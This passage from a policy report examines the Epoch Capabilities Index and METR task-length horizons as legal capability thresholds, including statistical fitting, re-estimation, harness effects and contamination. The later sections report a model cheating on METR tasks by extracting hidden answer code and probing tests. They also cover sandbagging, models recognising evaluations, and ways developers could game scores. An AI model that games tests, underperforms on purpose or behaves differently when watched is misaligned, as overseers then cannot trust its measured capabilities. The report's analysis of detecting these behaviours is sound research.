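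## Scales that outlast individual benchmarks: the Epoch Capabilities Index and task-length horizons

Whenever a regulator replaced a saturated benchmark in the formula proposed for the EU, the old scores and threshold would no longer apply. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 rarely have a useful test in common. For example, early GPT models would all score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while recent reasoning models would all score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

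Two measures outlast individual benchmarks by putting models and tests on the same scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates each benchmark's difficulty from models' scores. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, developed the time horizon, which measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person.

### How the index joins benchmarks together

Examiners have a similar problem when students sit different exams. They use item response theory, which estimates the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the idea to AI models and whole benchmarks:

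expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model's expected score is 50% when its capability equals the difficulty, and approaches 100% as capability rises above difficulty or 0% as it falls below.

The slope determines how quickly the score changes as capability increases. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, ARC-AGI and the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. A model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but about 35 on WeirdML.

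The software estimates each model's capability from its test scores. It can compare an old model and a new one that have never taken the same test if a third model has taken a test in common with each.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | Not tested |
| Middle | 80% | 20% |
| New | Not tested | 50% |

Rearranging the formula gives

C − D = ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ α

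If both slopes are 0.1, the middle model is 13.9 points above the easy benchmark and 13.9 points below the hard one, so the hard benchmark is 27.7 points more difficult. The old model's capability equals the easy benchmark's difficulty, and the new model's equals the hard one's, so the new model is 27.7 points more capable than the old one. The formula predicts that the new model would score 94% on the easy benchmark.

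Real scores never fit this neatly, and the slopes are unknown too, so the software searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the scores. Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks using 1,324 scores, less than a fifth of the 6,802 possible. PC1, by contrast, needs a complete table, so the EU proposal had to fill in missing scores.

### Why the zero and the unit are conventions

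In the example, adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would leave the gaps, and so the predicted scores, unchanged. Dividing every capability and difficulty by ten and multiplying the slopes by ten would also leave the predicted scores unchanged. The data can't determine where the scale starts or how large a point is, so someone has to choose both, much as the Celsius scale assigns 0 and 100 to the freezing and boiling points of water.

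Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, which gives GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One unit on the first scale is about 24 points on the second.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* therefore calls absolute ECI values meaningless by themselves, though differences between models can be compared. It also warns that the two reference points may change. If a statute set its threshold at 150 and Epoch AI later renumbered the scale, the statute would cover a different set of models. Lawmakers could avoid this by writing "at least as capable as GPT-5" instead.

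### What the index shows

The ECI of the leading model rose from about 126 for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 166 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. This rise is about twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

The index avoids some of the mistakes described in earlier sections. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, o1 scores 142.7, well above GPT-4o, probably its base model, at about 129, even though o1's reasoning training probably used little extra compute. DeepSeek-R1 scores 139.7 and DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1, whereas the trial of the EU formula put R1 near the bottom because R1 ran out of tokens. Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5-72B fall on opposite sides of the compute threshold but have nearly the same score, at 129.0 and 129.1.

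Some statistical evidence also supports summarizing capability in one number. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula explained 81% of the variation in scores on average. Ho and colleagues also used their capability estimates to predict METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Scores on GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%. But both measures draw heavily on reasoning and programming tasks, so their agreement can't show that either measures skill in other areas, such as biology.

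Specialised models are harder to place on a single scale. DeepSeek Coder 33B, a programming model, has an ECI of 95.6, slightly below LLaMA-7B, a much smaller general-purpose model. Epoch AI says specialised models can get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field. An ECI threshold could therefore miss a model that is highly skilled in one dangerous subject.

Even among the leading general models, the ranking depends on the subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* scores Astra at 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164 on a version of the index that covers only software engineering. Epoch AI publishes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering, which might help a regulator concerned with cyberattacks, but skill at programming differs from skill at breaking into systems.

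*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that equal steps on the index need not be equal steps in capability, because the statistical model determines their size. This matters less for a legal threshold, which only requires the index to rank models correctly, than for a forecast of when models will cross it. The essay also cautions that the apparent acceleration in both the ECI and the time horizon from 2024 could partly come from how they are measured, because researchers choose benchmarks with current models in mind.

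### How re-estimation moves models across a line

Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together, so new results can change the score of a model that nobody has retested. The table compares the September 2026 figures with those in an earlier edition from Epoch AI.

| Model | Earlier edition | September 2026 | Above a line at 147? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 148.75 | 147.51 | Both times |
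| Grok 4 | 147.42 | 146.91 | Only in the earlier edition |
| o3 | 146.76 | 147.06 | Only in September 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.42 | 146.93 | Neither time |
| o1 | 142.3 | 142.7 | Neither time |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.8 | 126.2 | Neither time |

Most of the changes are less than a point, which is negligible for someone studying a trend of 14 points a year. But if a law had set its threshold at 147, the changes would have removed Grok 4 from its scope and brought o3 into it.

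The uncertainty in each score is larger than these changes. Suppose a law covered every model with an ECI of at least 150, the level of GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.5 would be exempt because it scores 149.97, although its 90% interval runs from 148.0 to 152.7. GPT-5.1 would also be exempt, at 149.63. A law could instead cover only models whose whole interval is above 150, but it would then cover models later and would favour those with few published results, because their intervals are wider. Qwen3-Max's, for example, runs from 140.5 to 157.8.

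A fixed ECI threshold would cover more and more models over time, as a fixed compute threshold does. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, it was the only model scoring 150 or more. The September table lists at least 37 models at that level, including GPT-5.

The regulator could reduce the changes by freezing one edition of the index and using that edition's benchmark difficulties and slopes to score each new model. Once the newest models had nearly perfect scores on the old benchmarks, the regulator would have to add harder ones and fit the scale again. Early scores on a new benchmark are also a poor guide to its difficulty. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks, because almost every model was still scoring near zero on them.

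### Choices inside the index

The ECI has no maximum, but a model can be too good for the available benchmarks. Epoch AI includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for each benchmark's range. A model that scored above 90% on nearly every benchmark would get no ECI until somebody tested it on harder ones. A law that used the ECI would need a rule for models that don't yet have a score, since the most capable model could be one of them.

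Perfect scores cause another difficulty, because the S-shaped curve never reaches 100%. Epoch AI treats any score above 99.9% as 99.9%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a score of 99.9% by itself implies that the model is 69 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% implies 46. The model's other scores reduce this effect, but Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, criticises the index for depending on the cut-off.

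The original ECI software calculated the single set of values that best fitted the data. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry introduced a version that calculates a range of plausible values for each model, mainly to justify the uncertainty estimates better. This improves the index as a research tool, but if a law referred to the ECI, changing the statistical method would also change who is regulated.

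How researchers group questions into benchmarks also affects the results. Ho and colleagues use each model's average score on a benchmark, because results for individual questions are often unavailable. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would therefore make its questions count about twice as much.

### Human working time as a scale

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks (2025)*. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It does not measure how long the model works, since models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can do. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in that study.

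METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR relies on estimates for some that it could not time reliably. It then gives the model the same tasks, six times each, with tools and a limit on time and tokens. Finally, it fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

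chance of success = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope of the curve. The formula has the same form as the ECI's, with log₂ h as the capability and log₂ t as the difficulty. But METR gets the difficulty by timing people, so the result is in hours and nobody has to choose a zero point or unit for the scale.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.7.

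| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 2 hours | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 33% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

The model's 80% horizon is therefore about one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon, so a law would have to specify the success rate. The 50% figure may suit a regulator concerned with misuse, because an attacker can often try again after a failure. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result.

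A four-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do any four-hour job. The people METR timed were new to each task, so their times are closer to a new employee's than to those of someone who knows the project. The tasks have clear instructions and answers that software can check, and models do worse on messier work. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, but its data for many of them are less robust.

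### Corrections to METR's estimates

METR's estimates change too. When METR (2026) adopted a larger set of tasks in January, it re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 2 hours 17 minutes to about three and a half hours, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Most of the new values were within the old margins of error. But a law with a three-hour threshold would have exempted GPT-5 in 2025 and covered it in January 2026.

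METR could not easily have re-estimated all 33 models. Some were no longer publicly available, and the oldest would have needed major changes to the software that connects a model to its tools. If a law defined its threshold by the performance of an old model, the regulator would need to keep a working copy of that model.

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a setting that discourages extreme values when the software fits the curve. The correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A full 20% reduction would have put GPT-5's horizon back under three hours, two months after it rose above that level.

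### Beyond the longest tasks

METR can locate a model's 50% point only if some of its tasks are too hard for the model and others are easy enough. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It put the model's horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. If a law set its threshold at a 40-hour working week, that measurement could not show whether the model exceeded it.

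METR could measure longer horizons by writing longer tasks, but it would have to pay skilled people to spend weeks on each one, and several would have to succeed before it had a reliable estimate of how long the task takes. Epoch AI can add a harder benchmark to the ECI without measuring how long people take to complete it.

In June 2026, METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's task-length horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the model's cheating attempts (METR, 2026). METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

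| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, is so high because excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

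Under the usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. But on the ECI it is six points ahead, which is about five months of progress at the recent rate. The usual rule can therefore make a capable model look weaker than it is. Counting cheating as success can make a model look stronger than it is, since finding the answer key doesn't show that it can do the work. Still, a regulator worried about hacking might see the ability to get around a test's rules as a reason for more scrutiny.

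A horizon also depends on what the model is allowed to do during the test. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a different set of tasks and did not let the model write out its reasoning. It gives a rough 50% horizon of 15 to 40 minutes for Astra and warns that these tasks, too, are close to saturation. A reader who compared that figure with the 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol might wrongly conclude that Astra is far weaker.

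### Use in developers' safety evaluations

Developers already use both measures to assess their own models, usually alongside other evidence. METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. It judged the model a low-risk improvement on GPT-5, partly because nothing important had changed in the model's design or training.

METR had no reliable horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it relied on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI. It concluded that the model did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities. METR could combine this evidence because it was making a judgement, whereas a law with a threshold in hours would have required it to choose one of the three figures.

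Anthropic used a version of the ECI in its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview under its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary. Another page, *Epoch AI*, reports that Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. If a law referred only to "a capability index", two developers could follow the same published method and report different numbers for the same model.

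### How the two compare as legal measures

The ECI covers far more models than METR's list of task-length horizons. Epoch AI's September 2026 table lists over 200, from small open models to the most advanced. METR says its list is not a complete record of the most capable models, and its May 2026 update named Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon. Epoch AI had scores for all three. A regulator could require METR's test for every model, but somebody would have to run it.

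Measuring a task-length horizon takes about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks, because testers have to fix faults and check by hand for cheating. Fitting the original version of the ECI took a few seconds once the benchmark scores were available. Many of those scores come from developers, who may publish only their best results. Epoch AI tries to limit this bias by running some benchmarks itself and taking other scores from independent leaderboards.

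The time horizon is much easier to explain than the ECI. A legislator can understand "tasks that take a skilled programmer eight hours" without any training in statistics, whereas an ECI of 155 means nothing without other models' scores for comparison. Epoch AI partly addresses this by converting each ECI value into expected scores on particular benchmarks. The time horizon is also easier to misunderstand, though, because people may take it as the length of time a model can work alone or as a claim about all kinds of work.

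Each measure depends on a private organisation that could change its method, run out of money or stop publishing. The risk is smaller for the ECI, because Epoch AI's *Overview* links to the code and a regulator could run it. METR also publishes its analysis code and data, but keeps some tasks private so that developers can't train on them. A regulator that wanted to repeat the test would need METR's permission or its own set of timed tasks.

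The organisations also have ties to the companies they assess. Google DeepMind funded *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and some of its staff helped write the paper, although Epoch AI has full rights over the index. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

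The two measures are not fully independent of each other. According to *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost*, the statistician who had spent months examining the model behind METR's horizons was about to join Epoch AI. A government wanting a second opinion on either measure would have few specialists to ask.

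## What happens when legal duties depend on the score

Developers usually want high scores. In July 2026, OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out for itself. Its researchers read the model's attempts and found that two settings in the test software were lowering its score. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that changing them raised the score on the benchmark's public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. If a law had imposed duties on models that scored 20% or more, OpenAI would have had little reason to look for the problem, because the lower score would have kept the model exempt.

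### When reputation protects the score

Hobbhahn and colleagues, whose benchmark formula for the EU appears above, expect reputation to discourage developers from scoring low on purpose, because customers see the same benchmarks and would think the model was weaker. This deterrent works as long as the regulator and the customers look at the same score.

Developers have no customers to impress with models they use only in-house, but these models still matter to lawmakers. California, for example, requires large developers to report on the risks of using their models internally. A developer can also give the regulator a result from a basic test set-up and advertise a better result, and both can be true. Reputation also matters little close to the legal threshold, because customers wouldn't notice such small differences in performance. In the trial of the EU formula, about three questions on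 GPQA Diamond separated Mistral Large from the reference model, GPT-4o.

### Two official scores for one model

A harness is the software that gives a model a test and returns its answers. It also determines which tools the model has and how much it can remember. ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off. The table gives the scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

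| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A legal threshold of 80% would exempt Astra at every reasoning-effort setting with the Standard harness, but cover it at every setting with the other harness. Even within the Standard harness, a developer could move the score between 17.5% and 62.7% by changing the reasoning effort.

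The higher figure is more useful for marketing. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage, although the two scores came from different harnesses. A company trying to avoid legal duties would instead cite the 62.7%.

Puzzle games with many moves probably depend on memory more than most tests do, but the harness affects scores on other tests too. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro with a standardised harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's own Claude Code.

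Using the same harness for every model makes the comparison more consistent, but the ranking may still depend on which harness the regulator picks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings of the same models on the same tasks agree across harnesses. The estimates ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where 1 is perfect agreement. The lower figure is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.58. The paper recommends testing models with several harnesses. A regulator worried about misuse could use each model's best result, since an attacker would look for the set-up that works best.

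### Limits on run-time computation

A test also has to limit how many tokens a model may use. For *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models from Anthropic and OpenAI between ten and a thousand times the usual token budget and let them submit answers repeatedly. On several benchmarks, including FrontierMath and tests of hacking skill, scores kept rising well beyond the usual limit. Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, so a test whose token limit is fixed by a rule could underestimate each new generation by more than the last.

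Some of these gains came from telling the model whether each answer was correct. A hacker gets that feedback because an attack either works or fails, but a person with an unsolved scientific problem may not get it. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, recommend reporting a curve of scores at different budgets. Lawmakers who set a single threshold would have to choose one point on that curve.

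Larger budgets and extra harnesses make testing more expensive. Astra's score of 62.7% cost $26,098 to produce, far above the limit of roughly $1,000 per benchmark that Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest. *GardenBench* (2026) cites an estimate that the cost of benchmarking leading models grows 3- to 18-fold a year. Benchmarking still costs little compared with the roughly $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for a training run at the American threshold.

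### Test questions in the training data

Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, usually raises scores. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models for it by giving each a test question and letting it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test with their answers, and copied a spelling mistake. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, one of the four benchmarks in the EU formula, and 35% of the main GPQA set. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of GPQA.

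ERNIE had the highest average score of the four models across 20 benchmarks, at 85.2%. When the researchers marked every reproduced question as wrong, its average fell to 68.6%, the lowest of the four, and its HumanEval score fell from 100% to under 4%. This correction is harsh, because the model could probably have solved some of those questions without having seen them. But the method can also miss contamination, since a model may have trained on a question without reproducing it.

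Contamination doesn't always change the order of models. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared the results of 47 older public models on original and reworded questions from four benchmarks. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method could detect severe contamination, since two models that other researchers had deliberately trained on GSM8K test questions fell 10 and 17 places.

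The two studies are compatible. Contamination seems to have been spread fairly evenly among the older models, whereas ERNIE was far more contaminated than the models it was compared with. Evenly spread contamination matters less for a legal threshold if the threshold is a reference model's score on the same test, because both scores rise together. If the threshold is a fixed number, every contaminated model crosses it too early. A reference model with unusually heavy contamination sets the threshold too high, which exempts later models that are just as capable.

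A legal threshold would also give developers close to it a reason to keep test questions out of their training data. That would make the scores more accurate, but these developers might also be tempted to train their models on wrong answers.

### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. Developers can cause it through training or instructions, and a model might also do it without being told to. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites experiments in which leading models followed instructions to do badly on selected tests, and others in which models underperformed as part of their own strategy. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) warns that a model could evade legal capability thresholds by sandbagging, and gives the EU AI Act as an example.

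One way to detect sandbagging comes from psychologists who test whether patients are faking memory loss. Someone who knows none of the answers on a multiple-choice test will score close to chance, so someone who scores far below chance probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. Guessing on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions gives about 50 correct answers and rarely fewer than 37. A score of 20 would be suspicious, though DeepSeek-R1 scored even lower in the EU trial only because it ran out of tokens.

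This check wouldn't catch a developer who only wants to keep a model's score below a legal threshold. GPT-4o got about 87 of the 198 questions right in the trial. If the threshold were 87, a model able to answer 90 would need to get only four of those wrong, and its score would still be far above chance. *Below-Chance Blindness* also found that small models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answer, and the check would probably miss this too.

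Testers can look for other signs, such as correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer, or worse results on benchmarks than in real work. Adding random noise to a model's parameters can also restore ability that it was suppressing, but testers need access to the parameters. *Below-Chance Blindness* describes detection methods as still underdeveloped.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can behave differently in tests only if it can tell them apart from ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked whether each came from a test. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families.

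The researchers asked the models directly, so the results show how well they can recognise a test, but not how often they do so unprompted or whether it changes their answers. It is also hard to tell from a model's answers whether it has noticed a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau studied six models with public parameters in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) and found that the internal activity of all six distinguished tests from real use. Yet on an honesty benchmark, at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that it had noticed the test. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model so often said it was being tested.

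*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that explicitly telling 35 models they were being tested helped weak models and hurt strong ones that had been trained to follow instructions. The same effect in a regulator's tests would narrow the gap between weak and strong models, making them harder to separate with a threshold. None of these studies shows a model lowering its score to stay below a legal threshold, but they make that possibility harder to rule out.

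### Whether the proposed remedies would work

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose several remedies, starting with the fixed test protocol described earlier. On question-and-answer benchmarks, the protocol leaves a developer little room to choose a weak set-up. It is looser for agents because, they argue, the regulator needs to know which models are better, not how well each could possibly do. But which model scores best on an agent benchmark can depend on the harness. The protocol can also become outdated between the six-monthly reviews if a new model needs more tokens or a different kind of memory.

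Hidden test questions make it harder for a developer to train a model on the right answers or the wrong ones. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether three leading models could guess a missing answer option. They succeeded much less often on newly written problems than on existing benchmarks, which suggests less memorisation. But if the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can record the questions when the regulator sends them. The regulator would then need new questions for the next test, or a secure computer to run the model on. Hidden questions also don't help if the developer has suppressed the model's knowledge of a whole subject.

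Material that testers withhold from a model during a test may still have been in its training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found signs that Kimi K3.1 Pro had already learned grading rules withheld from it on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark for agents. These signs appeared in 14% of the tasks, compared with under 2% for the model's predecessor, although the counts come from an automatic judge.

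The study also proposes banning developers from training on test questions, whether to raise or lower a score, and using statistical analysis and whistleblowers to catch violations. A whistleblower can expose a deliberate scheme but may not know about questions that got into the data by accident. Statistical analysis is less dependable. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no detection method consistently reliable. Xiao and Cheng's main method, for example, missed models trained on reworded test questions until the researchers added newly written questions as a second comparison.

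A developer could also obey the ban but train on very similar questions. When testers changed the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the changed tasks may have been harder, but the fall suggests the model had learned habits specific to the original benchmark. A developer could use the same method to teach a model to do badly on a type of question without using any from the test.

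The most promising remedy is to let the regulator's own result override the developer's, so that a developer would gain little by reporting a low score. But the study's version applies only if the regulator gets a substantially better result with the methods the developer claims to have used. If a developer truthfully reported 62.7% from the Standard harness, the 99.9% from the other harness would not replace it. A stronger rule would count the best reliable result from any reasonable set-up. The regulator would need skilled staff, a testing budget and access to the model, including any model the developer keeps in-house.

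### Manipulating a compression score

Contamination is a smaller problem for compression scores, because a regulator can test the model on text written after its training ended. But concern for reputation would not stop a developer from deliberately scoring badly, since few customers choose a model by its bits per character (BPC).

Fine-tuning can also change a model's BPC without changing its usefulness to the same degree. For example, post-training made Seed-OSS-36B worse at compressing text, while extra training on news articles might improve a model's BPC on news but do little for its ability to program.

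A developer could deliberately worsen the score with almost no loss of performance. Suppose it multiplies all of the model's probabilities by 0.8 and spreads the remaining 20% evenly over the whole vocabulary. A typical token then takes about −log₂ 0.8 = 0.32 more bits to encode. At four characters per token, this adds 0.08 to the BPC. On the line fitted earlier to Huang and colleagues' results, that increase lowers the predicted benchmark score by about 11 points. But the tokens' ranking by probability stays the same, so a model that always picks the most likely token would give the same answers as before.

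A regulator could spot this trick, because no token would have a probability much above 80%. Fine-tuning could produce the same effect less obviously. The regulator could search for a correction that improves the model's BPC, such as a different temperature, but it couldn't be sure of undoing every change.

### Models close to the line

Test scores have some error even when nobody games the test, so a model whose true capability is just above the threshold can score below it. The same can happen when capability is predicted from BPC. The table shows how often a model that should be covered would be missed, assuming errors follow a bell curve with typical size s.

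| True score above the line by | One test | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 s | 31% | 16% |
| 1 s | 16% | 2.3% |
| 2 s | 2.3% | 0.003% |

Averaging n independent tests reduces the typical error to s ÷ √n, so four tests halve it. The regulator would have to fix the number of tests in advance and see every result. If a developer could run five tests and report only the lowest score, a model whose true score is one s above the line would have a 58% chance of scoring below it at least once (1 − 0.84⁵).

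Repeating a test doesn't remove errors that are the same each time, such as those from a weak harness. If b is the typical size of these errors, the total is

typical error = √(b² + s² ÷ n)

When b and s are both 2 points, a single test has a typical error of 2.8 points, and the average of four tests has a typical error of 2.2. Further repeats cannot bring it below 2 points. Both kinds of error can be large. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models on 15 customer-service tasks. Changing only the harness moved GPT-4o's score by up to 27 percentage points, while the noise in a single run was about 13 points. More runs would have reduced the noise but not the effect of the harness.

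A regulator could add a buffer by setting the legal line below the level that concerns it. In the EU trial, errors of 2.5 points on each benchmark gave a typical error of 0.13 in the combined score. A buffer of twice that size would lower the line from GPT-4o's 0.99 to about 0.73. A model whose true score equalled GPT-4o's would then score below the line only about 2% of the time. The lower line would also bring in three more of the 33 models: Mistral Large, GPT-4o mini and Amazon's Nova Pro. Nova Pro would still be a borderline case, only 0.006 above the new line, but misclassifying it would matter less because it is a weaker model.

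Models inside the buffer could take a second test before the full duties apply to them. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, propose something similar for the EU, with a capability threshold followed by more demanding safety tests, though they say suitable safety benchmarks are still being developed. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, used a language model to classify 194,955 questions from six widely used benchmarks and found none that tested the ability to evade human oversight, self-replicate or develop AI autonomously. The benchmarks mostly tested general knowledge, reasoning and bias, so more specialised tests may cover the missing abilities better.

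A buffer is much less effective against manipulation. If developers know the threshold and can lower a score by 0.2 without being caught, they can aim below 0.73 as easily as below 0.99.

### Checking scores and checking compute

Developers also report their own training compute, and they can stay just below a compute threshold too. Epoch AI estimates that GPQA Diamond scores rise by 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so using 10% less compute would lower the score by about half a point. That drop reflects a slightly less capable model, whereas a weak test set-up lowers the score without making the model less capable.

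To go undetected, a false compute figure also has to agree with other records, such as the number of chips, the length of the training run, the electricity used and any bills from a cloud company. These checks are rough, because a developer that owns its chips has no cloud company to confirm its figures, and the same chips may have run other experiments at the time. Inspectors might therefore detect a developer that reported half its true compute but miss one whose figure was 5% off.

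One advantage of scores is that a regulator with access to a model can test it again, whereas repeating a training run would cost far too much. But the regulator first has to know the model exists. If a developer uses a model only in-house, the first evidence may be the developer's purchases of chips and cloud computing.

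## Ways a regulator could use a capability measure

The European Commission could use a capability measure under the EU AI Act without new legislation. It could add the measure to the test for systemic risk, accept it as evidence that a model above the compute threshold is not very capable, or use it to justify designating a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. The American state laws give regulators less room to use such a measure, because they define a frontier model by compute alone.

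### The Commission's powers

The Commission can change the test for systemic risk through a delegated act, a rule it adopts under a power granted in the original law. Under Article 51(3), as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*, it must amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks and indicators when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". The capability test in Article 51(1)(a) has no numerical threshold, so a delegated act could add one. For example, the act could class a model as having high-impact capabilities if the model scores at least as high as GPT-5 on a named edition of the ECI.

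According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, thresholds and benchmarks should be strong predictors of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. The ECI is a reasonable predictor of general capability, but nobody has shown that the ECI, compression scores or time horizons predict systemic risk.

Until the Commission adopts such an act, a high benchmark score does not oblige a provider to notify anyone. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), only compute triggers the duty to notify. If a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP led every benchmark, Article 51(1)(a) would class it as a model with systemic risk, but on the Commission's reading its provider would not have to report it.

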